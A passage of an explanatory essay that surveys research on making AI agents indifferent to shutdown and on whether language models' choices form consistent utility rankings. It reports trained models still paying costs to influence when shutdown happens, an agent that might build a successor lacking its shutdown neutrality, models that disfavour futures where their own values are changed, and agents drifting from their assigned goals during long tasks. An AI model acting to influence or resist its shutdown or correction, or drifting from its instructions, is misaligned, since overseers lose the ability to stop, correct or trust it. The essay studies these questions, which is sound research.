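where *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the first round is 1. In the second round it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats the first length and 1.05 if it switches. But the agent can't remember what it chose before, so it can't switch deliberately. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as possible.

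Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents and it worked, though they trained them on only one grid at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 that they had not seen. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and usefulness by the share of available coins it collects, given the length it chose. On a single grid with two lengths, the maximum neutrality is 1, and a score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. With two different training algorithms, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than for agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because random choices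 kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models on written versions of the grids, with five possible answers. On new prompts, these models scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. An online account of the research, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a harder test, in which models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Giving something up was the most likely answer on more than half of the prompts before training and on almost none afterwards.

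This is encouraging, because the models had not trained on such choices. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and these models still did so about a quarter of the time. None of the tasks involved an agent that could resist a real shutdown or had much to gain from resisting. Cullen and colleagues make larger and more realistic environments a priority.

### What indifference costs

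In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In his example, an agent has two steps to live but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects an extra coin, whereas a neutral agent does so only half the time. If the longer life offered a thousand coins, the neutral agent would still give it up half the time. The usefulness score does not reflect this loss because it compares the agent only with others that live equally long. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always pressed the button would have the preference they want to remove.

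The loss should be smaller outside the grids. When every plan leaves every run length possible, Neutrality+ applies and the agent doesn't need to randomise. It can pursue its user's earnings steadily and plan for a long future in case it has one. But it still gives no weight to whether a plan would let it run for longer, so it misses any gains from doing so.

Money pumps might also give a capable agent a reason to close the gap in its own preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan, and that its designer needn't care whether philosophers would call this rational.

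An agent that is neutral about shutdown can still do other dangerous things. A comment on Thornley's earlier essay *The Shutdown Problem* describes a paperclip-making agent that builds a successor, which might not share its neutrality. The agent compares plans as if they could not affect its chance of being shut down, so it would have no reason to hide the project. That makes the successor easier to notice, but people might still not notice it in time.

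Thorstad also doubts that designers need the proposal. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running and still stop when they ask, and it can treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thorstad grants that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that such agents are still very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Thornley designed POST for agents that might ignore such a warning, so whether its drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how likely developers are to build them.

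## What language models' choices show

A language model is a program trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people approve of, but they don't write down a ranking of everything it might have to choose between. We can only find out by experiment whether its choices fit such a ranking. In experiments much like those on people, researchers ask the model for thousands of choices between two options and check the answers for cycles.

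### One noisy ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which one the model would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

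A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so they fitted a utility function with noise. Each event has an average utility μ and a variance σ². For each comparison, the theory draws a utility for both events from bell curves with these averages and variances, and the higher number wins. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x*, *y*) = Φ((μ*ₓ* − μ*ᵧ*) / √(σ²*ₓ* + σ²*ᵧ*)),

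where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a parrot has an average of 1.2 and a variance of 3.75, a kettle 1 and 0.25, and a mug 0 and 0.25. The model will choose the parrot over the kettle 54% of the time, the kettle over the mug 92% of the time, and the parrot over the mug 73% of the time. Its answers vary, but they follow one ranking more often than not.

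This theory fitted large models better than small ones. In the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in a quarter of them. The fitted utilities also predicted comparisons that Mazeika and colleagues had held back, more accurately for larger models.

They take the greater decisiveness of large models as a sign of complete preferences. The forced choice weakens this evidence, because a model that must answer A or B cannot leave a pair unranked. Pooling answers from the two orders of presentation can also hide a bias towards the event listed first. A model that always picked the first event would choose each event half the time, and the fitted function would treat this as a tie.

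Mazeika and colleagues then derived exchange rates from the utilities. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it may deny this preference when asked directly. The figure comes from curves fitted to many answers, so it means little if one utility function is the wrong way to describe those answers.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single fixed ordering is often the wrong description of a language model's preferences. They tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. For each pair, the models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which American city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with random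 letters as labels.

If each item has one fixed score, and the noise is independent and equally large for every item, choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. A model that usually chooses *x* over *y* and *y* over *z* must choose *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues measured how far each triple fell short of this and averaged the shortfalls. A limited number of answers will produce some shortfall by chance, so they also simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the single ranking that best fit the data.

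The real shortfalls were larger than chance would explain for nearly every model and task, even among answers to the same wording in the same order. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The typical excess shortfall varied widely. With wording and order held fixed, it was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

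This test does not strictly rule out Mazeika and colleagues' theory, which Chawla and colleagues name as one of their targets. The theory lets some events have noisier utilities than others, so a single ranking can produce choices that fail the test. In the parrot example, a single ranking generated all the numbers, but the model chooses the parrot over the mug 73% of the time, well short of the 92% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. Cycles like the one involving the athlete are harder to explain with the theory.

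Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings instead of a single one. Like the adviser whose favourite meeting place depends on the day, the model switches between rankings, but it follows each with some noise. They report the effective number of rankings, which reflects how often the model uses each. Two equally common rankings count as 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the answers and the other for 10%, they count as about 1.4.

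| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |

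The fitting procedure failed its own checks for the starred figures. The 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B may also be unreliable, because the method cannot find more than five rankings and its accuracy fell on simulated data with five rankings.

The figure for human answers to the moral dilemmas was 2.57. About 59% of the answers fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% fitted one that protects doctors and executives, and the rest fitted neither. Because the answers came from many people, the figure mostly measures disagreement between people. A similar figure for a language model measures how much one program's answers vary when it is asked the same questions repeatedly.

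The best evidence for the mixture is that it predicts new answers. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture and a single ranking to the rest, and compared their predictions for the pairs set aside. The mixture did at least as well in most cases. Its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and it had little or no advantage on jokes and populations.

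Several rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking of cities by population put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st out of 50. Two other rankings, which together made up 41% of the mixture, put it third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as factual confusion, which seems right. They interpret the mixtures on moral dilemmas as competing values, but they have no independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning, that the rankings they found correspond to anything inside the models.

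A mixture of rankings does not account for every violation either. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but those choices still failed the test of a single ranking with equal noise. Unequal noise might explain this. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise across comparisons can lead their method to detect extra rankings that don't exist.

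### Which wrong is worse

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five widely used models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. For each question, they described two wrongs in a sentence each and asked which was morally worse. Every wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. Comparing each principle with every other takes 21 questions. They asked these at six levels of severity and with the two wrongs in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

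They didn't need to ask any question twice. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, so they read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer. They then put each set of choices through three tests:

- In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking fitted loosely, meaning that the model followed it with a probability of at least ½ in every comparison.
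- In 8 sets, a single ranking fitted strictly, with a probability of at least 0.9 in every comparison.
- In 13 sets, some mixture of rankings fitted the probabilities.

The models' answers across the 36 sets have a good deal of structure. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 comparisons in a set, a consistent ranking of all seven wrongs would appear only about once in 416 attempts. GPT-5.2's answers had the most structure, with a loose ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and a strict one in 6. No other model had a strict ranking in more than one set.

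But when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two wrongs in each question, the ranking or its violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. A ranking may reasonably change between severity levels, since the wrongs themselves are different. A change that depends only on which wrong comes first is much harder to defend, although people's moral judgements also shift with the order of the cases.

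When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the disorder disappeared. Four of the five models now fitted both a loose single ranking and a mixture, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. A simplified example with three wrongs shows how averaging can do this. The numbers are the probabilities of choosing the first wrong as worse:

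| Comparison | One set | Another set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disloyalty | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Disloyalty or desecration | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cheating or desecration | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Each set contains a cycle that no mixture of rankings could produce. But the averages rank cheating as worst, then disloyalty, then desecration, and a mixture could easily produce those averages. Similarly, a tidy ranking based on the pooled answers in *Utility Engineering* may not describe how a model answers any particular form of the question.

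Even the shared ranking in the averages may have little to do with moral principles. Human raters judged the physical harm cases more severe than the disloyalty cases at every level, so the models may have been responding to severity instead.

### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures often beat a single ranking, whereas Wasson and colleagues found that a single ranking fitted far more often than a mixture did. The results conflict less than this suggests, because the studies mean different things by "fit". Suppose a model chooses between three options, and consider three possible patterns of answers:

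| *P*(*x*, *y*), *P*(*y*, *z*), *P*(*x*, *z*) | Loose single ranking | Strong stochastic transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | No | No | Yes |

The second pattern passes Wasson and colleagues' loose test, but Chawla and colleagues would count it as evidence against a single ranking. So the 36 loose fits don't contradict Chawla and colleagues' finding that a single ranking with equal, independent noise almost never fits.

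The two studies also test mixtures differently. Chawla and colleagues test whether a mixture predicts better than one ranking, which it can do without being exactly right. Wasson and colleagues test whether any mixture reproduces a set of 21 probabilities. Because they read those probabilities directly, they don't need to allow for sampling error, and each set either fits or doesn't.

The data also differ. Chawla and colleagues checked that violations of a single ranking remained when wording and order stayed the same, but they fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across different wordings and orders. Some of the rankings they found could reflect different responses to different prompts, and Wasson and colleagues' averages show that a mixture can fit pooled data even when it describes none of the separate sets. Fitting mixtures separately for each wording and order would test this.

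Finally, the studies used different models and measured their choices differently. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete answers, and some of their models reasoned at length first. If a model's reasoning varies between occasions, its final answers might well look like draws from several rankings. Wasson and colleagues used first-token probabilities, which they could not extract after reasoning, so they turned reasoning off. Their method also excluded Anthropic's Claude models, which don't reveal these probabilities. Models sometimes reach different conclusions when they can reason before answering, so the instability Wasson and colleagues found may not carry over to models that reason first. Reasoning may also add variation of its own.

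### Choosing portfolios

Financial choices are a simpler test than moral ones because researchers can control exactly how the options differ. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (how much the return varies). The models again had to answer with a single token. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any bias towards one position.

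After this correction, the models' choices were close to those of the textbook agent. When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk than the other, the models always favoured it. When two choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, the remaining choice agreed with it at least 95% of the time for eleven of the models and 86% of the time for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to each model's choices,

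*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means a stronger aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk averse, but to very different degrees. Suppose portfolio A offers a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B offers 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Qwen 3 8B has a β of about 0.0031, which gives A a utility of 4.6 and B 6.9, so it favours B. Ministral 3 8B has a β of about 0.0114, which gives A 3.6 and B −1.4, so it favours A. An investor who handed this decision to a language model would be adopting one of these attitudes to risk, probably without knowing which.

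The models did less well when something irrelevant changed. When offered two identical portfolios, most models picked the one in the same position almost every time. This does not hurt the investor, but the same bias can decide a choice between two portfolios that are nearly equal. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. On Buchanan and Foster's scale, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A shift in the odds by a factor of 15 would give a score of about 0.12. Such shifts mostly affect how strongly a model favours a portfolio, and reverse its choice only when the two are close. Still, a fixed ranking should not depend on which other options are offered. Gemma 4 31B was the most sensitive model here, even though it needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas.

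Training can change these attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, and their choices on new portfolios implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both copies also became much better at treating identical portfolios alike. A designer can therefore give an artificial agent a chosen utility function quite precisely, at least for one kind of question with a one-token answer.

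### From a ranking to a goal

Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations fitted one ranking, but that ranking reflects what the model has learned about cities, not a desire for them to be large. Its ranking of people in moral dilemmas might similarly reflect what it has learned about the answers people give. To count as a goal, a ranking should also guide what the model does when it isn't asked to compare two options.

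In one of several tests, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answers with the utilities they had already fitted. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over to a new kind of question, though the models still depart from it in a large minority of cases, and the test covered only what they said they would do.

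Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value situations for the outcomes they lead to. In 20 short scenarios, a starting situation could lead to a good or a bad outcome with different probabilities. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting situations matched the value of their likely outcomes, and the match disappeared when they substituted unrealistic probabilities. They also found that a simple statistical tool could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity. A mentalist would welcome this evidence from inside the model, but it shows only that the information is there, and the model might not use it when it acts.

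GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later fitted a hyperbolic discount curve much better than an exponential one. In a person, this would predict broken plans, as when Tess plans to wait for £100 and then takes £50. But GPT-4o answers each question separately and never reaches the day of payment, so these choices cannot show it abandoning a plan.

Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially their stronger ones. Omohundro's book-loving agent reasons the same way about the arsonist. But a model can rank such a future low without trying to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

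During a long task, an agent may also gradually depart from its assigned goal, which is called goal drift. Suppose an agent is told to reduce a warehouse's energy use. After several hundred steps, many spent reading messages from staff about late deliveries, it starts hiring faster vans. It may have adopted the staff's goal as its own, lost track of its instructions, or reasonably concluded that the staff were entitled to change them. To tell these apart, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent the original instructions and the current state of the warehouse, and see whether it also hires the vans. They could then give another copy the staff's messages without the long history.

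Choices between pairs of options are a poor guide to the result of such a test. GPT-5.2 ranked wrongs more consistently than the other four models, but it answered every question without a history of earlier work. Buchanan and Foster also used separate sessions to test the attitudes to risk they had trained into their models. A model could pass every test of paired choices and still drift from its goal after a day's work. A model whose moral rankings change with the order of the options might still carry out a long task faithfully, if its instructions are clear enough that it rarely has to rank anything for itself.
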